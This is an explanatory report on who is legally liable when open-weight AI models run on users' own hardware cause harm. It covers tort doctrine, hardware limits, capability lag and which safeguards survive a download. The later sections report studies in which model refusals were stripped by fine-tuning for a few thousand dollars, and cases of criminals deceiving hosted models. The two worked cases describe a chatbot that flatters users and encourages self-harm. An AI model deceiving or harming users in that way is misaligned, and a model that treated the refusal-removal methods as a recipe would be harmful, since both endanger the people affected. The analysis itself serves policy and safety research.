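# Who is responsible for harm caused by AI models that run on users' own hardware

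## What changes when a model runs on the user's own computer?

Most people use artificial intelligence through a website or an app. The model runs in a data centre, and the company operating it can read the exchange, block it or shut the service down. But anyone can download many capable models and then run them on a private computer without an account or an internet connection, and the developer may never know.

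When an AI model running on a user's own computer contributes to an injury or a crime, those who might be legally liable are the organisation that published the model's files, anyone who altered them or passed them on, the makers of the software that runs them, and the user. The victim may be unable to hold any of them liable. Courts have little precedent to follow so far. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that American judges have begun to hear the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose AI models, but the suits cited there are against companies such as OpenAI and Character Technologies, which offer their chatbots as online services.

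### What the user downloads

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Ramakrishnan's simplest example is y = 3x + 1, where the fixed numbers 3 and 1 determine y for any x. A language model works the same way but has billions of fixed numbers, called weights. Software converts the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by one large table of weights after another, and converts the result back into words.

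A training program, rather than an engineer, sets a model's weights, which start out more or less random. The program gives the model the words "The cat sat on a", compares its guess for the next word with "mat", and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess closer. It repeats this across much of the text on the internet. The finished weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can run it. But nobody can read the weights as a programmer reads code, so if a chatbot tells a child to hurt herself, there is no faulty line of code to identify as the cause.

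Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model and released its weights, uses it to add skills and to make the model decline some requests, such as those for help with building weapons. These trained refusals are one kind of safeguard against misuse or dangerous behaviour. Other safeguards, such as a filter that checks each message or an age check at sign-up, are separate from the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model, including to remove its refusals.

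An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but most releases leave out the training data and training process, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The label also doesn't specify where the model runs, which matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible for harm.

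A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. Customers use it through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. They don't have access to the weights.

A customer can also rent a machine from a cloud company and load an open-weight model onto it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts this as "self-hosting". One reason to rent is the price of the hardware. The paper puts the graphics chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more. The customer can alter the weights and switch off any filter, but the cloud company owns the machine, has the customer's account on file and can turn the machine off. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) argues that models in data centres are easier to oversee than models on home computers because they need investment and a physical presence.

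A local model runs on hardware that the user controls, whether a laptop, a workstation or a company's own server. This is the only arrangement in which the user has both the weights and the machine, so no outsider need have a record of the conversation or a way to end it. This privacy is a large part of the appeal. Sokhansanj describes researchers who use local models to anonymise radiology reports, and lawyers who worry that a cloud service's logs could expose what their clients tell them. Someone who uses a local model to plan a burglary gets the same privacy.

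### The chain of parties

One company often does nearly everything behind a hosted chatbot, while an open release splits the work among several parties. A modifier retrains or otherwise alters the released weights and uses or republishes the result. A repository, such as the website Hugging Face, stores and distributes model files. A developer writes the program that loads the weights and lets the user type to the model. An app maker builds the model into a product for others, such as a companion app or a coding assistant, and decides which data and tools it can reach. The remaining parties are the user and the victim, who may be the same person. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, describe AI in general as a stack of components controlled by different parties, and they think it is too crude to ask whether the whole stack is open or closed.

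| Party | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can read conversations, add filters, correct the model, suspend a user or withdraw the model | Sees nothing after the download; can publish a better version, which nobody has to install |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes through the developer's interface, if at all; the developer can revoke the result | Changes the weights freely and can republish them; does not see later use |
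| Repository | Usually plays no part | Can check, label, restrict or delete the files it stores, but not copies on other machines |
| Maker of the program that runs the model | Usually the provider itself | Chooses default settings and warnings; sees use only if the program reports back |
| App maker | Sees what passes through its app; can add limits; depends on the provider | Chooses the model, tools and permissions; sees use only if the app reports back |
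| User | Sees the conversation; cannot alter the weights directly | Can alter the model, remove filters and delete records |
| Victim | Can seek the provider's records, through a court if necessary | May not know which model was involved, or whose |

The biggest change is for the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can do when it hosts its own model, which is to monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

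In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and could not take back if the model turned out to have the same fault.

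Providers do not always use their powers over hosted models well. Ramakrishnan calls the safeguards on hosted models "decidedly imperfect", and customers have removed refusals from hosted models through the provider's own fine-tuning service. An app maker can also keep some oversight of a local model by shipping it inside a program that updates itself and sends reports back to the maker, as long as the user leaves those functions on.

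### Two cases

Two hypothetical cases illustrate how harm can arise. In the first, a lonely teenager installs a free program on a home computer and uses it to download an open-weight chatbot, which nobody has altered since its release. The teenager talks to it every night for weeks. The chatbot begins to agree that things are hopeless, then encourages self-harm, and the teenager is seriously injured. This is the malfunction case, because the harm comes from the model's own behaviour. Families have sued over teenagers' conversations with hosted chatbots, and Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five of these suits.

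In the misuse case, the user means to do harm. A modifier has taken an open-weight model, trained away its refusals and put the result on a repository. A stranger downloads that version, runs it at home and uses it to break into a medical clinic's network. The clinic cannot open its records for days, and a patient whose treatment is delayed gets worse. The intruder did not need the skill to alter a model. Tse and colleagues stress that once one capable team has removed the safeguards from an open release, ordinary users can download its version.

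### The legal terms

Both cases fall primarily under tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, and each state has its own version. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that people owe this duty to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they have a contract.

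Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing must prove four things. The first is that the defendant owed a duty of care to people in the victim's position. The second is breach, which means that the defendant did less than a reasonable person or company would have done. Courts judge this partly by safety statutes and industry practice. The third is causation, which means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. The fourth is a loss for which courts award damages, or money to compensate the victim.

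Each step of a negligence claim can fail when the model runs locally. The duty is much narrower for emotional distress and purely financial loss than for bodily injury. Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly released model that draws a minor into sexualised conversation and causes severe distress, and concludes that nobody would be liable under existing negligence doctrine. In the malfunction case, the claim would be far weaker if the teenager had suffered anguish but no physical injury. In the misuse case, a developer would ask whether the intruder could have broken in with some other tool.

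The developer would also argue that the break-in was a superseding cause, which is a later act, often a crime, that a court treats as ending an earlier party's responsibility. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly treat a third party's misuse as a superseding cause only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. But they add that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

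Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm even if they were not careless. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays for the damage, however good the fence was. American courts also apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they are slow to add new ones.

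Product liability is the set of rules under which makers and sellers are liable for harm from defective products. Some of these rules impose strict liability, and others resemble negligence. Roughly, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires, and one important test is whether it is as safe as consumers can legitimately expect. It is unclear whether an AI model counts as a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled this even for ordinary software, and that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

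Criminal responsibility is a separate matter. The state prosecutes and must meet a higher standard of proof, and the main result is punishment. The intruder in the misuse case has almost certainly committed a crime, but a conviction may do little to cover the clinic's or the patient's losses. To recover those, they need a civil judgment against someone who can pay, and the intruder may well be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay or out of the court's reach. In the malfunction case, probably no one committed a crime.

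### Responsibility and control

One attractive principle is that responsibility should follow control, because control shows who could still have changed the outcome. The founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, defends this principle in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). On this view, developers are responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, repositories for the checks and information they provide, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. Several of them may share responsibility for one incident.

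Under the principle, responsibility for a hosted chatbot is fairly clear, because the company that trained the model often also runs it and can monitor it. The principle also works when one identifiable party made the change that caused the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is then misdiagnosed, the university may properly be liable, and it is hard to believe that a court would also hold the developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

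Responsibility is harder to assign when a model runs on the user's own computer, because no one controls both its release and its use. The user has no say in how the developer trains the model or whether it publishes the weights. After release, the user decides how to use the model, and the developer can't control what happens.

In the malfunction case, the user in control is the teenager, who is also the victim. A teenager with the files could in theory have retrained the model or put a filter in front of it, but it would be absurd to put much weight on that. The Drupal essay uses the term "meaningful control", and the word "meaningful" is important here because the teenager's control was mostly theoretical. The developer knew far more about the model and could have tested for this behaviour before release, but it could do nothing on the night the conversation went wrong.

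The principle rightly makes the intruder responsible in the misuse case. But someone who controlled an earlier step can also be responsible for another person's later wrong. The same essay mentions that in many American states a bar can be liable for harm done by a visibly drunk customer whom it kept serving. Unlike a bartender, who can see the customer, neither the developer nor the modifier sees who downloads the model. Still, the modifier removed the refusals on purpose, which seems much closer to serving the extra drink than the original release was.

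The underlying disagreement is about whether a developer that gives up control of a model also gives up responsibility for it. Perhaps a developer should not be responsible for events it had no power to stop, or perhaps it should be responsible for choosing to give up that power when it knew it could never recall the weights. American law offers some support for both views. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts typically decline to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control. Product liability, however, covers goods that have already left the factory, and a carmaker cannot defeat a claim over defective brakes by pointing out that the car was in the customer's possession.

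## How capable are locally run models, and how widely are they used?

Home computers can run fairly strong models, which is why a developer's loss of control over downloaded weights matters. On standard tests, the best model that fits on a gaming PC does about as well as the best hosted models did six to twelve months earlier, though it has less factual knowledge. The largest open-weight models still need a server. Nobody knows how many people run models at home, and the best evidence on adoption is about companies.

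### What fits on which machine

To run a model at a usable speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights, also called parameters, in memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the size of each one. Many developers store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At that size, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 GB, which is more than a gaming graphics card has. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model needs 15 GB.

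| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each | Smallest typical machine for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | An $80 single-board computer |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | A PC with a good gaming card |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | A top-end laptop with 128 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Two linked desktops with 512 GB each |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | A data-centre server |

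Running a model takes more memory than its weights alone. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI calculated how large a model would fit on two Nvidia gaming cards. It allowed slightly more than half a byte per parameter, about 7 GB for the model's working record of a conversation of some 6,000 words, and 2 GB for other software. On those assumptions, the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters. The RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost under $2,500, can hold one with about 40 billion.

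Longer conversations leave less memory for the model. Some models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the working record can then grow to about 16 GB. By the same calculation, the larger card would hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters, unless the user compresses the record too. A program on a machine with less memory may instead drop the oldest part of the conversation. In the malfunction case, the dropped part could include the teenager's first signs of distress.

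Kimi K3, by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is far too large for any of this hardware. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The research firm SemiAnalysis dates its release to 27 July 2026 and lists the weights as already being in a 4-bit format, so the 1,400 GB in the table is the size after compression. The weights alone would fill 44 RTX 5090 cards. K3 is a mixture of experts, which means that it consists of many parts and only a few of them work on any one token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. It therefore uses only 104 billion parameters for each token. This saves a lot of computation but little memory, because the next token may need different parts.

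People with money can buy hardware that falls between a gaming PC and a data centre. Alpha Insights, a personal blog, describes how an enthusiast ran an earlier Moonshot model, the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, on two linked Apple desktops. The model produced 24 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

Speed is the other limit. A PC without a large graphics card can hold a 27-billion-parameter model in its ordinary memory, but *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a study of models for clinical text, measured only 2.4 tokens a second on a desktop with a 2022 processor and 0.6 on a machine with a 2018 laptop processor. At those speeds, a 500-word answer would take about five minutes on the first and eighteen on the second. A lonely teenager is unlikely to chat every night with a model that slow, but an intruder might well leave one running overnight.

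Much smaller models can run at roughly reading pace even on very cheap hardware. *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for language lessons on home computers, cites community measurements of 4 to 9 tokens a second for a 3-billion-parameter model on an $80 single-board computer.

### What compression costs

The 4-bit figures depend on quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. The software divides the weights into small blocks, rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 available values, and stores a scaling factor for each block so that those values cover the right range. The compressed model does the same calculation as the original, but with slightly inaccurate weights.

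Compressing a model to 4 bits per parameter usually lowers its quality only slightly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the Hugging Face website, puts the loss at 1 to 3 points on an index where the best laptop models then scored about 46, though this is the author's rule of thumb and not the result of a controlled test. The post also describes a more aggressive method that compresses DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 81 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. This method keeps the most sensitive parts at 8 bits, and the author expects a slightly larger loss than at 4 bits.

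An average can hide the failures that matter most to a user. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis, the founder of a small software business, complains of endless loops and invented facts, which show up most in models compressed to fit a consumer graphics card. Ellis found the local model worth paying for but still wouldn't leave it unsupervised.

Compression also makes it harder to say whose model caused a harm. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so a home user can run the same weights that OpenAI tested. But an outside programmer made the small version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Anyone who compresses another developer's model and republishes it is a modifier, even if they only wanted to save memory. The developer's safety tests may not apply to the copy on the user's machine.

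### How far home models trail the frontier

Epoch AI's August 2025 study, *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, is still the most careful estimate of how far models that run on consumer hardware lag behind the best models. For each period, its researchers identified the best open-weight models that would fit on a single top gaming graphics card at 4 bits. They fitted one trend line to those models' scores and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, then measured the gap between the lines in months.

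The lag was 7.4 months on a set of graduate-level science questions, 7.3 months on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, and 6.3 months on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

These three shorter figures are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. They may also be too low. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for well-known tests, and the longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that. The scores on Artificial Analysis's index also come from full-precision versions run on servers, while home users run compressed ones.

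Epoch AI has not listed a repeat of the study, but other results from 2026 allow a rough check. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with two new models that can run on a MacBook after quantisation. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium setting, and Google's Gemma 4 31B matched its low setting. This suggests a lag of about eight months, but the lag behind the frontier was longer because GPT-5 was stronger at its high setting.

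The index that Epoch AI published with an analysis in May 2026 provides a second check. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3. The margins of error overlap, but on the central estimates the small model had not quite caught up with o3 after ten months. Epoch AI's original range of six to twelve months therefore still looks about right, and the upper half seems more likely.

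The same analysis found that the best open-weight models of any size trailed by only four months on average, or six on a stricter definition of catching up. These figures describe models such as Kimi K3, which home users can download but can't run, though public discussion often applies them to open-weight AI in general. K3 ranked fourth worldwide on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

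By August 2026 the advantage of larger models looked smaller still. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that this 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* page now gives the model a score of 20. The two scores are not comparable, and a near tie on one set of tests may not hold on another. Newer models have also overtaken Qwen 3.8 27B. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini share first place in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a live ranking of small open-weight models.

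A single score also doesn't show that the home model is relatively good at carrying out tasks but relatively weak on factual knowledge. In the April comparison, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5's medium setting by 55 to 46 on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. But it scored −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that also penalises made-up answers. Artificial Analysis notes that smaller models generally do worse on this test and that extra reasoning doesn't close the gap.

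Users can compensate for some of local models' limitations by choosing a suitable model for each question. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models answered 88.7% of test questions correctly when each question went to the most suitable of more than 20 models. This overstates the accuracy an ordinary user would get, because they have only one or two models and don't know in advance which will answer correctly. Qwen3-14B alone answered about 60% correctly, and gpt-oss-120b about 72%.

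Having a model attempt a task several times is a more practical way to improve its results. A personal computer serving one person has spare computing power, which it can use to produce several answers at once. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model with one, and used less memory, time and energy. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out a good answer. Code can be tested, and an intruder can see whether a break-in worked, but a teenager asking for advice has no comparable way to check the answers.

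The models a computer can run also keep improving after its owner buys it. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open-weight model that would run on a 128 GB MacBook Pro. The best model scored 10 on an intelligence index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, with the same amount of memory. The author says that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, which assumes that a model with twice the score is twice as intelligent. The upward trend is still clear, so a list of harms that require a server will soon be out of date.

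### How many people run them

People who run models locally are hard to count because the models don't have to send usage data to anyone. None of the available substitutes directly measures the number of users.

Download counts are the most visible measure of how widely local models are used, but they don't show how many people use them. A repository counts requests for files, so a company that loads one model onto a hundred rented machines may add a hundred downloads, while a family sharing a computer adds one and someone who copies the files from a friend adds none. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio have made it easy to download and talk to a model, but the number of installations doesn't show how many people kept using the programs, or for what.

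Security researchers can scan the internet for computers where a program like Ollama accepts requests from strangers. Such a scan finds models that are running, which a download count can't do. But it misses most private use, because Ollama by default accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. An exposed server may well be in a data centre.

Including phones and laptops with built-in models would greatly increase any count of local use. Responsibility for these devices raises different questions, however, because the manufacturer normally chooses the model, updates it and decides what it may do. Company surveys are also an imprecise measure of local use, since a firm that reports using open-weight models may run them on its own hardware, rent a machine, or pay another company to host them.

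This last distinction matters because renting access to a model is cheap. At least ten companies host Qwen3.8 27B, a model that would fit on a gaming graphics card, and Artificial Analysis lists a price of $3 per million output tokens. The price of an RTX 5090 would buy about 800 million of them. Someone who only wants the model's answers therefore has little financial reason to run it at home, and people who do presumably care more about privacy, control or independence from a provider.

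The most detailed recent evidence on companies' use comes from a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models, published in November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The chairmen reported that American businesses already use these models widely, "but much of that use is hard to track". A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

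The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the three companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen say businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough to compete with leading American systems.

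Examples from three large technology companies can't show how common the practice is. The chairmen also wanted to warn the country about China, so they had little reason to play down the numbers. Still, the finding that use is hard to track is believable, partly because it weakens their claim to know how widely the models are used. This difficulty also affects victims, because a customer harmed by a renamed model inside an app may be able to identify the app maker but not the model's developer.

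None of this shows how many private individuals run a model at home, a number that both sides of the argument about liability need. Without it, nobody can say whether a handful of known injuries means that local models are dangerous or remarkably safe, or how many people would lose something useful if developers stopped releasing weights.

### Which harms need a server

The malfunction case can occur on a home machine. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129, well below the small Qwen3.5 model's 145. GPT-4o is the hosted model whose overly flattering update OpenAI withdrew. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card can therefore be more capable than one that has already shown this fault. Even a 3-billion-parameter model can produce conversation at reading pace, and its poor factual accuracy might make it worse to confide in.

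Locally run models can also write fraudulent messages, fake reviews and propaganda. These need fluent text, which small models produce easily, and a criminal can correct the occasional mistake. The limit is volume, since one home computer can write many emails overnight but can't hold thousands of live conversations at once.

The misuse case depends on how well the clinic protects its network. A home model that can use tools and check its own results could plausibly help a stranger try known weaknesses against old, unpatched software. Discovering or building new attacks is harder, and the strongest evidence that models can do it comes from ones too large for a home PC. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Its predecessor,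 GLM-5.2, has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 375 GB when stored at 4 bits each.

Even these large models are worse at hacking than the best hosted models. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, and the American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

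AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two hosted models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the general lag of six to twelve months between hosted models and those that run on gaming cards applied to hacking, models of that level would reach gaming cards between October 2026 and April 2027. October looks too early, since the best server-sized open models were only getting close in the autumn, but April is only a few months away.

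The House chairmen cite public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack resembles the misuse case, except that the targets were banks rather than a clinic. But DeepSeek also offers its models online, so we can't tell from the model's name alone whether it ran on the attacker's own machine.

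It is harder to judge how much a home model could help with biological or chemical weapons. Its weak factual knowledge should limit what it can contribute from memory, but a user can give it documents to read. A model that is good at following many steps may then be more useful than its score on a knowledge test suggests.

If causing a harm requires a server, the cloud company that rents out the server is often one more party to pursue. But a criminal group or a government can buy its own server and run even Kimi K3 locally.

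## Which safeguards and monitoring still work after a download?

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards that its developer trained into the weights, and people can remove those. One research team removed them from one of the most capable open-weight models of 2026 for about $4,400. The filters, logs, age checks and account bans around a hosted model are part of the provider's service, so they don't come with the files. Researchers are working on safeguards that would still work after a release. Their best results concern knowledge about biological weapons, and would probably not have helped the teenager in the malfunction case or the clinic in the misuse case.

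### What happens to each safeguard

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the weights | Customers can weaken them only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider offers one | Work as well as before until someone removes them |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The provider can check every message | Work only if the app maker or user installs them and leaves them on |
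| Identity and age checks | The provider can require them at sign-up | A repository can ask before a download, but people can pass copies on |
| Usage logs | The provider can keep them and search them for misuse | Exist only if the program saves them; the user can delete them |
| Account bans | The provider can close an account, though the person may open another | There is no account to close |
| Updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who install them |
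| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Ends downloads from one source; existing copies keep working |

Safeguards that users want for their own protection can still work reasonably well after a download, but those meant to restrain users against their will mostly can't, because they depend on someone else controlling the machine.

A filter can do either job. Meta and other developers publish filters, often small models, that anyone can download. In the malfunction case, the maker of the free program could have included a filter that checks for signs of self-harm and switched it on by default. The teenager would probably have left it on. The intruder in the misuse case would not have installed a filter.

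Trained refusals still work on an unaltered local model, but they may weaken over time. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as the effect of the safety training fades. This could affect the teenager, who talks to the chatbot every night for weeks. A hosted provider can run a second system to detect this decline, but on a home computer the weakened refusals may be the only safeguard.

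Identity checks are the clearest example of a safeguard that stays with the provider. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it promised to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. It also listed request screening, monitoring and refusal training as precautions. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is in the files that people download.

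Logs and licence bans also do little after a download. A local program may save conversations on the user's disk. A parent could find the teenager's conversations there, but the intruder can delete his, leaving the clinic with little evidence. A licence can forbid criminal use, but a developer that doesn't know who is running its model has no practical way to enforce the ban.

Losing automatic updates also has an advantage, because a local model can't change without its owner's consent. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update in 2025, by contrast, reached people who had never asked for it. A company that has tested a local model thoroughly can keep using the exact version it tested, so it might not benefit from automatic updates, even though a teenager would.

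### What hosted monitoring catches and misses

Providers' own reports show that monitoring can stop a crime in progress. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. The crime resembles the misuse case, except that the model was hosted. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a detector for similar behaviour and shared technical details with other organisations.

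But the criminal had already reached 17 victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a similar case. In September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude against about 30 targets, and it believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group had lied to the model about its purpose. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and warning victims, and by then the group had broken into a few of the targets. These cases suggest that monitoring is better at limiting damage than at preventing it.

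These reports contain only the misuse that providers found, so they don't show how much providers miss. Outsiders have also found plenty of misuse. According to the Korean news site asiae.co.kr, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the North Korean hacking group Famous Chollima used ChatGPT and Gemini, and that the group's criminal activity doubled in 2025. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a more serious case that emerged in September 2026, in which someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Anyone who blames a harm on the decision to release weights has to compare it with hosted models as they are, including their use by criminals.

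Monitoring also matters when the user is in danger. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was more than a million people. Developers cannot make such an estimate for local models.

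Monitoring protects users only if someone acts on what it detects. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that its systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that the company never intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegation is true, monitoring did not make his conversations any safer, though his parents do have records to support their lawsuit.

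The same records are the strongest argument for running a model at home. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright suit by the *New York Times*. The order lasted until September. It affected people who had no part in the dispute, some of whom had presumably told ChatGPT about their health, their marriages or their clients. If they had used a local model, OpenAI would have had no conversations to preserve. Any rule that restored monitoring to local models would take this protection away from everyone who uses them to catch the few who misuse them.

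### The price of removing refusals

GLM-5.3 is the best-documented example of how little trained refusals can do after a release. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also covers the delay. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Z.AI released the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, so the extra safety work took at most eleven days.

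Five weeks later Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's refusals 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

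*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the study, reports that Anthropic's researchers used three techniques and tried each variant 50 times in a simulated setting, with success rates of 64%, 92% and 100%. The least successful technique needs only ordinary access to a model, so the researchers could try it on Claude, which refused. The other two need more control than Anthropic gives its customers. The study therefore compares two ways of supplying a model as well as two models. The method of supply matters more for responsibility, because Z.AI could have trained GLM-5.3 better and still not have prevented the attack that always worked.

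That attack changes the model's weights. It took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of graphics-chip time and cost roughly $4,400. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did as well as before on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours of chip time, or $1,200. Other people had put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, so most users would not have to pay for the attack themselves.

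The harm that follows depends on what the model can do, and the two main assessments of GLM-5.3 differ on this. CAISI had published its own on 17 September. These are the results that Vonk reports from both:

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
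| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| ExploitBench | CAISI | 61.1% | Best American result: 100% |
| ExploitGym, another test of building attacks | CAISI | 9.4% | Best American result: 44.4% |

By Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 had almost caught up with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, but by CAISI's figures it was well behind. The results differ partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with its own model from five months earlier, while CAISI compared it with the best American score. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, but still called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date".

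Nobody seems to dispute that GLM-5.3's refusals can be removed. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had already warned that users can get around an earlier model's safeguards when they host it themselves. As Vonk points out, Anthropic sells hosted models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so the company gains if people think open weights are dangerous. Vonk also notes that Anthropic left out Z.AI's delay.

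Sometimes a model's safeguards allow harmful uses even before anyone removes them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, allowed it to act as an agent and help develop attacks on software. A user who wanted that help could have got it without modifying the model. This weakens the developer's best defence in the misuse case, which is that whoever modified the model made it dangerous.

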